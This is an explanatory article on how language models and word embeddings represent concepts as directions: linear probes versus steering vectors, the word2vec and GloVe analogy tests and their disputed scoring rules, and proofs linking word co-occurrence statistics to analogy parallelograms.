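# Linear geometry of concepts in learned representations: word-vector analogies, feature directions and geometric memory

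## What it means for a network to represent a concept as a direction

A neural network computes with numbers, so its input must first be turned into lists of numbers. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using the surrounding text. The list that represents a whole input at a given layer is called the input's activation at that layer, and researchers often use the last token's list for this. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its lists holds 4,096 numbers.

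Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, the activations of a layer with 4,096 of them mark a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called that layer's representation space. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "is plural" or "mentions a bridge". Since 2013, researchers have found many features that correspond to a direction in such a space, meaning that the activations shift along a particular line as the property changes. They have also found some features that trace circles and curves. The definition of "having a direction" varies between papers, which causes some of the disagreement about these findings.

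### The geometry of two vectors

Suppose a model with two-dimensional embeddings gives "cat" the embedding (4, 3) and "cats" the embedding (3, 4). The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, which gives 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. By Pythagoras, each vector has length 5. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, 24/25 = 0.96, which is the cosine of the angle between them (about 16 degrees). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths.

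The projection of "cats" onto "cat" is the part of "cats" that lies along the line through "cat". Here it is 24/25 of (4, 3), or (3.84, 2.88). The offset from "cat" to "cats" is the plain difference, (3, 4) − (4, 3) = (−1, 1). If "is plural" has a concept direction in this space, a vector along which the numbers change as that one feature changes, then (−1, 1) is the obvious first guess. (All of this presupposes a particular way of measuring lengths and angles, an inner product, which training does not fix.)

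### Reading, changing and shared offsets

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that the term "linear representation" had three different meanings.

The claim that a network represents a concept as a direction can mean several things. One is that a linear probe can read the concept from the network's activations. The probe is a set of weights w and a threshold b, which a researcher fits to labelled examples so that w·h + b is positive when the activation h comes from an input with the concept and negative otherwise. Another is that the concept can be steered, meaning that adding some vector to the activation changes the model's output in that one respect and leaves the rest unchanged. The oldest is that whenever two inputs differ only in the concept, their representations differ by the same offset, up to length,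 as in the well-known claim that king minus queen is parallel to man minus woman.

By definition, any one of these can hold without the others. An invented example with four words at one layer of a model shows how a probe can succeed where the other two fail.

| Word | Activation | Probe score (second number minus first) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | −1 |
| dogs | (2, 5) | 3 |
| horse | (6, 5) | −1 |
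| horses | (1, 5) | 4 |

The probe w = (−1, 1) separates singular from plural without error, but the offset from "dog" to "dogs", (0, 4), is perpendicular to the offset from "horse" to "horses", (−5, 0). Adding the horse offset to "dog" gives (−3, 1), which is further from "dogs" than "dog" itself is.

Now suppose that the later layers use only the sum of the two numbers, for something unrelated to grammar. Adding 3×(−1, 1) to "dog" gives (−1, 4). The probe score rises from −1 to 5, so the probe now classifies the word as plural, but the sum is still 3 and the model's output doesn't change. Adding αw to h always changes w·h by α times the squared length of w, whatever the model does with h. So when a researcher steers with a probe's own vector, the increase in the probe's score is not evidence about the model.

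Real networks can behave like this too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining trained networks, warns that an activation may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested how much a language model depends on a property by removing it from the model's activations and measuring how well the model still predicted words. Removing grammatical dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87.0 points, whereas removing the labels for names of people, places and organisations lowered it by only 10.8. The paper concluded that even when a probe predicts a property well, the model may not use that property later.

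A probe can also pick up a concept that correlates with the one it was trained to detect. In Park and colleagues' example, if French text happened to be mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to respond partly to maleness. It would score well on similar text, but its direction would mix the two concepts.

Even when a network uses a feature, the vector that reads it can differ from the vector that adds it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on this example, suppose each unit of "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and each unit of "happy" adds (1, 1). A text with 2 units of "cat" and 3 of "happy" then has the activation (5, 3). The dot product with (1, 0) is 5, which is too high because it also counts the 3 units of "happy". The dot product with (1, −1) gives the correct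 value for "cat", 5 − 3 = 2. But adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (6, 2), which represents 4 units of "cat" and only 2 of "happy", so it changes "happy" as well. Garg and colleagues prove that the two vectors for a single feature can be nearly perpendicular, although they must point in nearly the same direction if both have length close to 1.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the size of this gap in three language models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their starting point was the mean difference, Δμ: the average activation of inputs with the feature minus the average of inputs without it. A good probe tilts away from Δμ in order to avoid directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. They wrote the tilt as a sliding scale,

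w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ records how activations vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for that variation, and a very large λ gives back Δμ itself. They then tested probing and steering along the whole scale, at a layer a little short of halfway through each model, always comparing steering vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

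For both truthfulness and sentiment, in every model, probing worked best when λ was near the average within-class variance. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times larger, which gives a direction close to the mean difference, Δμ. A random example with the feature outscored a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time on the best probe, but only 60 to 89% of the time on Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as Δμ did, while for sentiment it steered about as well as Δμ. Whether the difference between the best probing and steering directions matters seems to depend on the concept, and two concepts are too few to estimate how often it does.

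*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that steering a model can work even when the answer can't be read from its activations. For tasks such as giving a word's opposite or its past tense, Nadaf averaged a model's activations over prompts with 15 worked examples, subtracted the average over prompts with none, and added the result to the activation of a fresh prompt. To test whether the answer was already readable, Nadaf applied the model's own final output step to every intermediate layer of the unsteered prompt. Out of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked in 10 where the answer was unreadable at every layer. In 3 others, the answer was readable but steering failed. These cases don't fit well with the view that steering is a harder achievement that includes reading. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that turn images and instructions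 into actions, orders the claims roughly that way, from extracting a correlated signal up to steering by editing it.

These cases are weaker than the title suggests. A small non-linear probe did recover the answer in 5 of the 10, so in those the answer was present but the original method of reading missed it. And on Nadaf's own interpretation, the added vector carries an instruction ("give the opposite"), which is a different feature from the answer his test looked for. Still, evidence that a concept can be read from a direction does not show that the direction can steer the network, or vice versa.

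### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The general claim that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The idea goes back at least to the king and queen result of 2013, but the name became common only recently. For *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase. They found three from before 2022, all using it in unrelated senses, then 2 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They attribute the increase to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues.

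In a 2024 post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the usual wording covers two very different claims. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong form all or the vast majority are. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak form is good but the strong form is much more speculative, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't show what the other features look like.

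Smith's doubts bear on how networks store facts. Language models can state many facts for which nobody has found a matching direction. Only the strong form implies that these directions exist and have yet to be found. Smith's alternative, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something tacitly. For example, a chess program may always move its knights correctly because of how its computations run, with nothing inside it that represents the rule.

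Lee and colleagues have a different objection, that the weak form can hardly be wrong. If a feature turns out to be circular, a defender can reply that it was never among the "some" features the weak form covers. The strong form is easier to refute, at least in the survey's version, which replaces Smith's "vast majority" with "all". One well-established exception is enough to refute that version, and the survey lists several, including days of the week.

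They argue that a claim becomes testable once it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset, so they recommend testing claims this specific instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. Changing any of the four can change the answer.

- The model matters because each new one brings new representation spaces, and a result about last year's model carries no guarantee for this year's.
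- As for layers, the main theorems, including those of Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer, just before the model picks its next word. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and why they do is an open problem.
- Features with the same name can differ. One study of "gender" asks whether "king" can become "queen", and another looks at sentences about nurses.
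- On the dataset, the same word vectors can do well on one analogy test and badly on a larger one.

With these fixed, the survey defines two claims. A feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a specified change to the activation produces the matching change in output. The first claim is about probing and the second is about steering, a distinction that recurs in the experiments above.

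This seems right as far as it goes, but a claim about one feature at one layer of one model on one dataset is modest, and the investigator still has to choose the tolerance. The survey also finds that a substantial share of the literature never tests the hypothesis, but assumes it in order to justify a linear tool. A failed linear probe may only mean that the structure is present in non-linear form.

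### From word counts to vectors

According to Lee and colleagues, it is still unexplained why some features are represented linearly and others are not. One possible explanation starts from how often words occur near each other, and a four-word example is enough to show the mathematics.

Imagine a tiny collection of text containing only "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus". Count how often each word occurs close to each other word, or close to another copy of itself. Say that every word meets its own kind 8 times, its natural partner (cat with dog, car with bus) 6 times, and each of the remaining two words 3 times. Each row of the table of counts then adds up to 20, and the whole table to 80. If the words were scattered at random, every cell would hold 20×20/80 = 5. Dividing each count by 5 and subtracting 1 gives the excess over chance:

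| | cat | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **dog** | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **car** | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **bus** | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a normalised co-occurrence matrix. Many papers instead take the logarithm of the ratio to chance, called the pointwise mutual information (PMI). When the ratio is near 1, the PMI is close to the excess over chance. For example, if "cat" and "dog" co-occur 1.2 times as often as they would by chance, the excess is 0.2 and the PMI is 0.18.

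An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying the table above by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives a first entry of 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6. The other entries are 1.6, −1.6 and −1.6, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.6. It separates animals from vehicles. Two more eigenvectors, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), have eigenvalue 0.4 and separate cat from dog and car from bus, respectively. The last one, (1, 1, 1, 1), has eigenvalue 0 and contributes nothing.

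To turn these eigenvectors into embeddings, we scale each one to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each word's coordinates are its entries in the resulting vectors. With the top eigenvector alone, "cat" and "dog" both get the single number 0.63, and "car" and "bus" both get −0.63. The products of these numbers approximate the table. Between the groups they give −0.4, which is exact. Within each group they give 0.4, where the true values are 0.6 for a word with itself and 0.2 for the two different words. With all three useful eigenvectors, "cat" becomes (0.63, 0.45, 0) and "dog" becomes (0.63, −0.45, 0), and the dot products reproduce every cell. For example, the dot product of "cat" and "dog" is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

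This method, called low-rank factorisation, replaces a large table with one short vector per word, chosen so that dot products between the vectors approximate the table's entries. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table has 2.5 billion cells, while vectors of length 300 need only 15 million numbers. The approximation loses fine detail. Reducing the example to one dimension kept the difference between animals and vehicles but erased the difference between cats and dogs.

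Word2vec, a widely used method for learning word embeddings from text, does something very close to this. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) builds on earlier proofs that word2vec embeddings of dimension d can be expressed through the top d eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence matrix, so raising d adds finer distinctions. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) obtains embeddings the same way from the ratio matrix and uses it to derive the conditions under which pairs of words share an offset. The same algebra applies whatever the table records. If a table has a 1 wherever a fact links two items and a 0 everywhere else, its top eigenvectors will tend to reflect the broad groupings among the facts.

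Much of this geometry might have a single source. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the circle formed by the months, the curve formed by the years and the map formed by cities all come from regularities in how words co-occur. It is less clear whether this also explains the directions that probes find in the middle layers of a language model, or the vectors that steer it. Stored facts are harder still to explain this way. Some networks trained only on isolated pairs arrange their embeddings by the overall structure of the facts, a finding known as geometric memory, even though they could store each fact as a separate entry in a table of weights, with embeddings that reveal nothing about it. It remains open whether all these regularities are one phenomenon and whether they account for how networks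 store facts.

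## Word-vector analogies: the test and its disputed scores

The oldest evidence that networks represent concepts as directions comes from word embeddings. By 2013 researchers had found that simple arithmetic on word vectors could complete "man is to woman as king is to ...", and a team at Google built a test of 19,544 such questions. Scores soon reached 75%, but later work showed that they depended heavily on the choice of questions and on a rule about which answers count. Most of these results date from 2013 to 2019 and concern embeddings that give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas a modern language model's activations for a word change with context.

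### How word2vec and GloVe learn their vectors

Word2vec, which Google released in 2013, learns embeddings by predicting which words occur near each other. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced its skip-gram version. In this version, a very small network takes one word of a text and predicts the few words before and after it.

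Each word has two vectors, an input vector v for when the network predicts from it and an output vector v′ for when it is the word to predict. Suppose the text contains "the queen of Denmark". Given "queen", the network should predict "Denmark", so the dot product of v for "queen" and v′ for "Denmark" should be high. Turning dot products into exact probabilities would take a sum over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words, at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided this sum with a method they called negative sampling, in which the network only has to tell the real neighbour from k words drawn at random. For each pair, training increases

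log σ(v′(Denmark) · v(queen)) + Σ log σ(−v′(r) · v(queen)),

where the sum runs over the k random words r, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the dot product with "Denmark" is 2, σ gives 0.88, and training pushes it closer to 1. If a random word such as "carburettor" has a dot product of 1, its term is log σ(−1) = log 0.27, and training pushes that dot product down. A k of 2 to 5 is enough for large datasets.

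Two adjustments reduce the influence of very common words. The program draws the random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. It also skips each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text is skipped 98.6% of the time. The network is trained without any labels for plurals or capital cities.

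GloVe, from Stanford, starts instead from a table of how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole text. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fitted vectors so that

w(i) · w̃(j) + b(i) + b̃(j) ≈ log X(i, j),

where X(i, j) is the count for words i and j, w and w̃ are the two vectors that each word has, and the b terms are one number per word. Rare pairs get less weight in the fit. Pennington and colleagues chose this form so that differences between vectors would carry meaning. In their text, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, while "water" and "fashion" had ratios close to 1. If the b terms absorb the overall frequencies of "ice" and "steam", the offset from "steam" to "ice" has a dot product of about log 8.9 = 2.2 with the context vector for "solid" and about −2.5 with the one for "gas".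 Why different pairs of words should share an offset is a further question, which the next section takes up.

### How the test scores an answer

The Google test has 14 relations. Five are about meaning or general knowledge, such as countries and their currencies, and nine are about grammar, such as plurals. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand for each relation and combined the pairs into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, gave about 2,500 questions.

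To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the program computes b − a + c and finds the word, other than a, b and c, whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the result. Only the exact expected word is correct, so a synonym counts as a mistake.

Excluding the input words from the possible answers can strongly affect the result of an analogy test. In an invented example with three-dimensional embeddings, the sum for "man is to woman as king is to what?" is woman − man + king = (1, 2, 3) − (1, 1, 3) + (5, 1, 2) = (5, 2, 2).

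| Word | Embedding | Cosine similarity with (5, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1, 2) | 0.99 |
| queen | (4, 3, 3) | 0.96 |
| prince | (4, 1, 4) | 0.91 |
| woman | (1, 2, 3) | 0.70 |
| man | (1, 1, 3) | 0.68 |

The official rule excludes input words such as "king", so the program answers "queen" and scores a point. If input words are allowed, it answers "king" and scores nothing, because the offset from "man" to "woman", (0, 1, 0), is too short to move the sum far from "king". But that offset points in broadly the same direction as the offset from "king" to "queen", (−1, 2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.82. So a wrong answer when input words are allowed does not show that the offsets are unrelated.

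### The scores of 2013 and 2014

Mikolov and colleagues first compared several networks trained on the same 320 million words. Skip-gram scored 55% on the meaning questions and 59% on the grammar questions, against 9% and 36% for an older recurrent network. In their second paper, skip-gram with negative sampling, trained on a billion words of news, scored 61% on the whole test. The vocabulary had 692,000 words, so a random guess would almost never have been right.

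GloVe scored 75.0% when trained on 42 billion words. Much of this improvement seems to have come from more text and different training settings. GloVe scored 71.7% when trained on 6 billion words, and skip-gram scored 69.1% when Pennington and colleagues trained it on the same amount of text.

These averages also depend heavily on one kind of question. Two of the 14 relations are about capital cities, and they supply 5,030 of the 19,544 questions and more than half of those about meaning. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) trained their own GloVe vectors, whose accuracy was 79.6% over all questions but 67.8% when each relation counted equally.

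### A broader test

The same researchers built a larger and more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations, ten from each of four types: inflection (grammatical endings), word formation, word meaning and general knowledge. Each relation has 50 word pairs. If a question has several good answers, BATS accepts any of them. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, found that the same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google test but only 28.5% on BATS.

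Most of the correct answers were on inflection questions. According to Drozd and colleagues, GloVe's accuracy was 59.9% on inflection and 31.5% on general knowledge, but only 10.9% on word meaning (synonyms, opposites, parts and wholes) and 10.2% on word formation (such as "able" to "unable").

Scores differ even more between individual relations. The scores below are for embeddings that Gladkova and colleagues made by factorising a table of PMI values, much like the four-word example in the previous section. GloVe scored higher overall, but it did well and badly on the same relations.

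| Relation | Example | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens, Greece | 77 |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71 |
| Verb and "-ing" form | follow, following | 71 |
| Comparative | strong, stronger | 61 |
| Superlative | strong, strongest | 57 |
| Opposites without a middle | up, down | 33 |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25 |
| Whole and part | car, engine | 3 |
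| Animal and its sound | dog, bark | 3 |
| Animal and its young | cat, kitten | 2 |
| Noun and "-less" form | life, lifeless | 0 |

The method answers only a quarter of the questions about gender, the relation in the famous example, correctly. The scoring rule partly explains some of the low scores. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the correct answer is "white", which the rule excludes because it is one of the input words. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found that this affects relations such as colours, national languages and the young of animals. It can't explain the failures in word formation, where the answer is never one of the input words.

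### How much the nearest neighbours contribute

The answer to an analogy can be correct without the offset contributing to it. If "bananas" is already the closest word to "banana", then adding almost any short vector to "banana" and picking the nearest word other than "banana" will give "bananas". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured this by comparing the standard method with simpler ones that ignore some of the input, including one that ignored a and b and returned the word closest to c.

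On one set of word2vec vectors, the standard method scored 60% overall. The nearest neighbour alone scored 24% overall but 70% on plurals. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time. The baselines did poorly on superlatives. High scores are therefore weak evidence of a shared offset for plurals, but better evidence of one for superlatives.

Linzen also reversed the questions, and the average score fell by 11 percentage points. The offset from state to city is just the offset from city to state with its sign changed, so reversal shouldn't affect a score that measures only how consistent the offsets are. The score for cities and states fell from 69% to 17%, which is perhaps unsurprising because many cities share a state. But the score for well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, although each country has only one. The relations whose scores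 changed most under reversal tended to be those where the nearest-neighbour score changed most (a correlation of 0.72).

Rogers and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested GloVe and word2vec on BATS. The standard method worked best when the input words and the answer were all close together, and its accuracy fell as they moved apart. They suggest that this is why word-formation analogies are so hard. "Man" and "woman" occur with many of the same verbs, such as "sit" and "sleep", so their vectors should be similar. "Happy" and "happiness" are different parts of speech and occur in different contexts, so the answer lies further away.

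Accuracy falls sharply when the input words are allowed as answers. In Linzen's test, the closest word to b − a + c was then c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, which leaves at most 2% for correct answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and saw accuracy on the Google test fall from 74% to 21%. The difference between 2% and 21% may come from the vectors. The drop was smaller, from 75% to 47%, with a scoring formula that multiplies and divides the cosine similarities instead of adding and subtracting them.

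Nissim and colleagues were mainly concerned with claims about social bias. A widely repeated result was that embeddings complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". The official rule excludes "computer programmer" as an answer, however close it is, but it came first when they allowed it. "He is to doctor as she is to ..." gave "nurse" under the official rule and "doctor" without it. They conclude that this test is a poor way to detect bias, not that the embeddings are free of bias, which other methods had already demonstrated.

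Allowing the input words can also mislead, though. The same vectors then complete "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "king". This doesn't show that they treat "king" as a gender-neutral word, so getting "doctor" back isn't evidence of fairness either. The test doesn't show how short many offsets are when it excludes the input words, or which direction they point when it allows them. Linzen accepts that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the words in the question, but he points out that building this into the program makes its success weaker evidence about the geometry.

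### Which relations have consistent offsets

One scoring method tests only the direction of the offset. It picks the word d for which d − c is most nearly parallel to b − a, however far d is from c. Drozd and colleagues found that GloVe scored 33.5% this way on the Google test and 7.5% on BATS. The correct word has to rank above about 300,000 others on direction alone, so 33.5% is far too high to be chance, and many offsets are close to parallel. But it is less than half of the standard score, so the usual test depends heavily on how close the correct word is to c.

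A single pair of words may also give a poor estimate of an offset. "Queen" is the name of a band as well as a title, so the offset from "king" to "queen" includes more than gender. Drozd and colleagues therefore averaged the offsets of all the other pairs in a relation and added the average to c. They also tried a method that doesn't use offsets. They trained a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a word was of the right kind, such as a capital city, then multiplied this probability by the word's closeness to c and chose the word with the highest product. The percentages of correct answers for skip-gram vectors on BATS were as follows.

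| Type of relation | One offset | Average offset | Classifier and closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| General knowledge | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Word formation | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Word meaning | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

The results for word formation are the most informative. Averaging barely helped, so noise in individual pairs was not the only problem. Yet the classifier, a linear probe on the embeddings, raised the score fourfold. A linear probe seems able to pick out words ending in "-ness", for example, even though no single offset leads reliably from each adjective to its noun. This is a real example of the difference between reading a feature and having a shared offset, which the previous section illustrated with dogs and horses.

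The parallelogram model holds up fairly well for inflection, particularly comparatives and superlatives. It has some support for capitals, but their high scores fall when the analogies are reversed, which makes those scores weaker evidence for the model. For plurals, the Google test can't distinguish a shared offset from closeness between the words. Synonyms, parts and wholes, and most word formation show little sign of a shared offset on any of these tests. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared the model with human ratings of how similar two relations are, and the model captured some relations much better than others.

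### Vector arithmetic inside transformers

Mikolov and colleagues had already noticed that analogy scores improved with more training data even for recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear. They took this as a sign that non-linear models also tend toward a linear structure. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, show some of this structure too. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, the final layer of Llama 2 7B has shared directions for gender, plurals, translation, and countries and capitals, but researchers did not find one for parts and wholes, a relation that also failed on BATS. Gender does better in Llama 2 than it did in the static embeddings, although the tests are too different for a close comparison.

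The type of relation matters, but so does how often its words occur together. Lee and colleagues also list 2025 work by Merullo and colleagues, which found that two other language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, represent relations linearly when the words often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not when they rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives. A model might therefore represent one kind of fact linearly and another in a different way. A later section covers how researchers decode such facts.

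Finding a direction in a transformer's activations doesn't show that the model answers questions by adding an offset. Nadaf's steering vectors, from the previous section, look much like average offsets, but each seemed to encode an instruction such as "give the opposite", so the later layers still had to compute the answer. The model can follow that instruction for "up" and "hot" even if the offset from "up" to "down" is unrelated to the offset from "hot" to "cold".

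## Why word co-occurrence produces analogy parallelograms

Word2vec is trained only on which words occur near which others, yet the offset from "man" to "woman" comes out roughly parallel to the offset from "king" to "queen". Most explanations start from a 2014 result that word2vec's dot products approximate a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values. The remaining step is to explain why two pairs of words with the same relation should differ in the same way throughout that table. The most detailed answer so far, from 2025, treats each word as a list of attributes, such as "royal" and "female", that independently affect which words appear near it.

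### Word2vec and the PMI table

In word2vec, each word has an input vector v and an output vector v′, and training compares each real neighbour with k random words. Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked out which dot product is best for a given pair of words. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, state the result as

v(i) · v′(j) = PMI(i, j) − log k.

A short calculation shows where this comes from. Let x be the dot product, P(i, j) the share of all neighbouring pairs that consist of i and j, and P(i)P(j) the share that chance would give. Averaged over the whole text, the pair contributes

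P(i, j) log σ(x) + k P(i)P(j) log σ(−x)

to the quantity that training increases. This is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when P(i, j) σ(−x) = k P(i)P(j) σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the best x is the logarithm of P(i, j)/(k P(i)P(j)), which is the formula above. For example, if "queen" and "Denmark" co-occur 20 times as often as they would by chance and k is 5, the best dot product is log(20/5) = 1.39. Because of the −log k, researchers say that word2vec factorises a "shifted" PMI table.

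The calculation assumes that the program draws its random words in proportion to their frequency, not their frequency raised to the 3/4 power. It also assumes that each dot product can take its best value, which requires vectors with very many dimensions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, point out that real embeddings always have too few dimensions for this, so word2vec can only approximate the table. Its approximation is not the least-squares fit. The PMI of two words that almost never co-occur approaches minus infinity, so a least-squares fit concentrates on those pairs, and its vectors do much worse on analogies.

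### From equal ratios to equal offsets

Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe around ratios of probabilities. In terms of ratios, "man is to woman as king is to queen" becomes the claim that

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

for every context word x, where p(x | king) is the probability of finding x near "king". Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, give some examples. Both ratios should be close to 1 for "food", above 1 for "Henry" and below 1 for "Elizabeth".

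The logarithm of the left-hand ratio is PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen), because the overall frequency of x cancels. Replacing each PMI with a dot product plus log k makes log k cancel too, which leaves

v′(x) · (king − queen) ≈ v′(x) · (man − woman).

Suppose "he" is three times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and three times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Then the offsets king − queen and man − woman both have a dot product of log 3 ≈ 1.1 with the output vector of "he". This equation fixes only each offset's component along that vector. But in a 300-dimensional space, 300 such equations with linearly independent output vectors determine an offset completely, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of context words. If the ratios match for every context word, the two offsets must be equal.

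*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves that offsets are equal if and only if the ratios are equal. The proof covers embeddings that reproduce the shifted PMI table exactly. Real embeddings only approximate the table, and real ratios only roughly match, so a full explanation has to show that these errors don't destroy the parallelogram.

### Three proofs and what they assume

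Arora and colleagues model text as generated by a "discourse vector" c, which represents the current topic and changes slowly. Each word w appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)), where v(w) is the word's vector. They also assume that the word vectors are spread about evenly in all directions (isotropy). From these assumptions they prove that PMI(i, j) is approximately v(i) · v(j)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's result, this one covers vectors with few dimensions.

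When Arora and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia to match PMI values, the fit was loose, with an average error of 17%. Errors of this size are typically larger than the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up, so they could easily make the method fail. The proof shows that most of the error cancels, as unrelated errors do when a straight line is fitted through many scattered points. In their data, an offset had to satisfy 68,430 noisy equations, one for each context word, with only d unknowns, where d is the number of dimensions. The relative error shrinks to about √(d/n) of its original size, where n is the number of words, which is about 1/15 for 300 dimensions. This could also explain why short vectors do better on analogies than full rows of the PMI table.

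Ethayarajh and colleagues don't assume isotropy, which other researchers found generally doesn't hold for skip-gram vectors. But they do assume that the vectors fit the table exactly, that every word occurs near itself at the same fixed rate, and that input and output vectors differ only in scale. Under these conditions, the length of the offset between two words depends only on PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), so pairs that share an offset must have the same sum. They calculated this sum for the Google test's word pairs on Wikipedia. The more it varied within a relation, the lower the relation's accuracy tended to be (a correlation of −0.70). For capitals of well-known countries, which typically occurred near the country's name over 3,400 times, the variance was 0.3 and accuracy was 95.4%. For currencies, which typically occurred near the country's name only 19 times, the variance was 4.0 and accuracy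 was 9.2%. Counts this low are unreliable, so currencies might share an offset that can't be detected in such sparse data.

Allen and Hospedales treat an analogy as a kind of paraphrase. If "man is to king as woman is to queen", then "king" and "woman" together should predict the same nearby words as "queen" and "man" together. They prove that the embedding of "queen" equals king − man + woman plus explicit error terms. One term measures how badly the paraphrase fails, and the others measure how much the words within each pair depend on each other. The dependence terms have opposite signs for the two pairs, so they tend to cancel. The proof assumes nothing about how the vectors are spread, but it does assume that compressing the PMI table into short vectors roughly preserves sums, which they don't prove for word2vec.

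None of these proofs explains why ordinary text should have matching ratios or paraphrases. They also don't predict which analogies will appear first as the vectors get longer.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues address both questions in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. Their model draws on psychology experiments in which people describe words by listing features. It represents each word as a list of d attributes, each either +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal, feminine or masculine, and adjective or noun. Every combination of values is a word, so there are 2ᵈ words.

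Each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, both values of every attribute are equally common, and a pair of words gets a factor of 1 + s for each attribute they agree on and 1 − s for each attribute they disagree on. The product of these factors is the ratio of the pair's co-occurrence to chance. Multiplying them assumes that attributes act independently, so agreeing on gender changes the ratio by the same factor whether or not the words are royal.

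"King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so every other factor cancels in the ratio p(x | king)/p(x | queen). With a gender strength of 0.3, the ratio is 1.3/0.7 for every masculine x and 0.7/1.3 for every feminine x. "Man" and "woman" also differ only in gender, so p(x | man)/p(x | woman) has exactly the same values.

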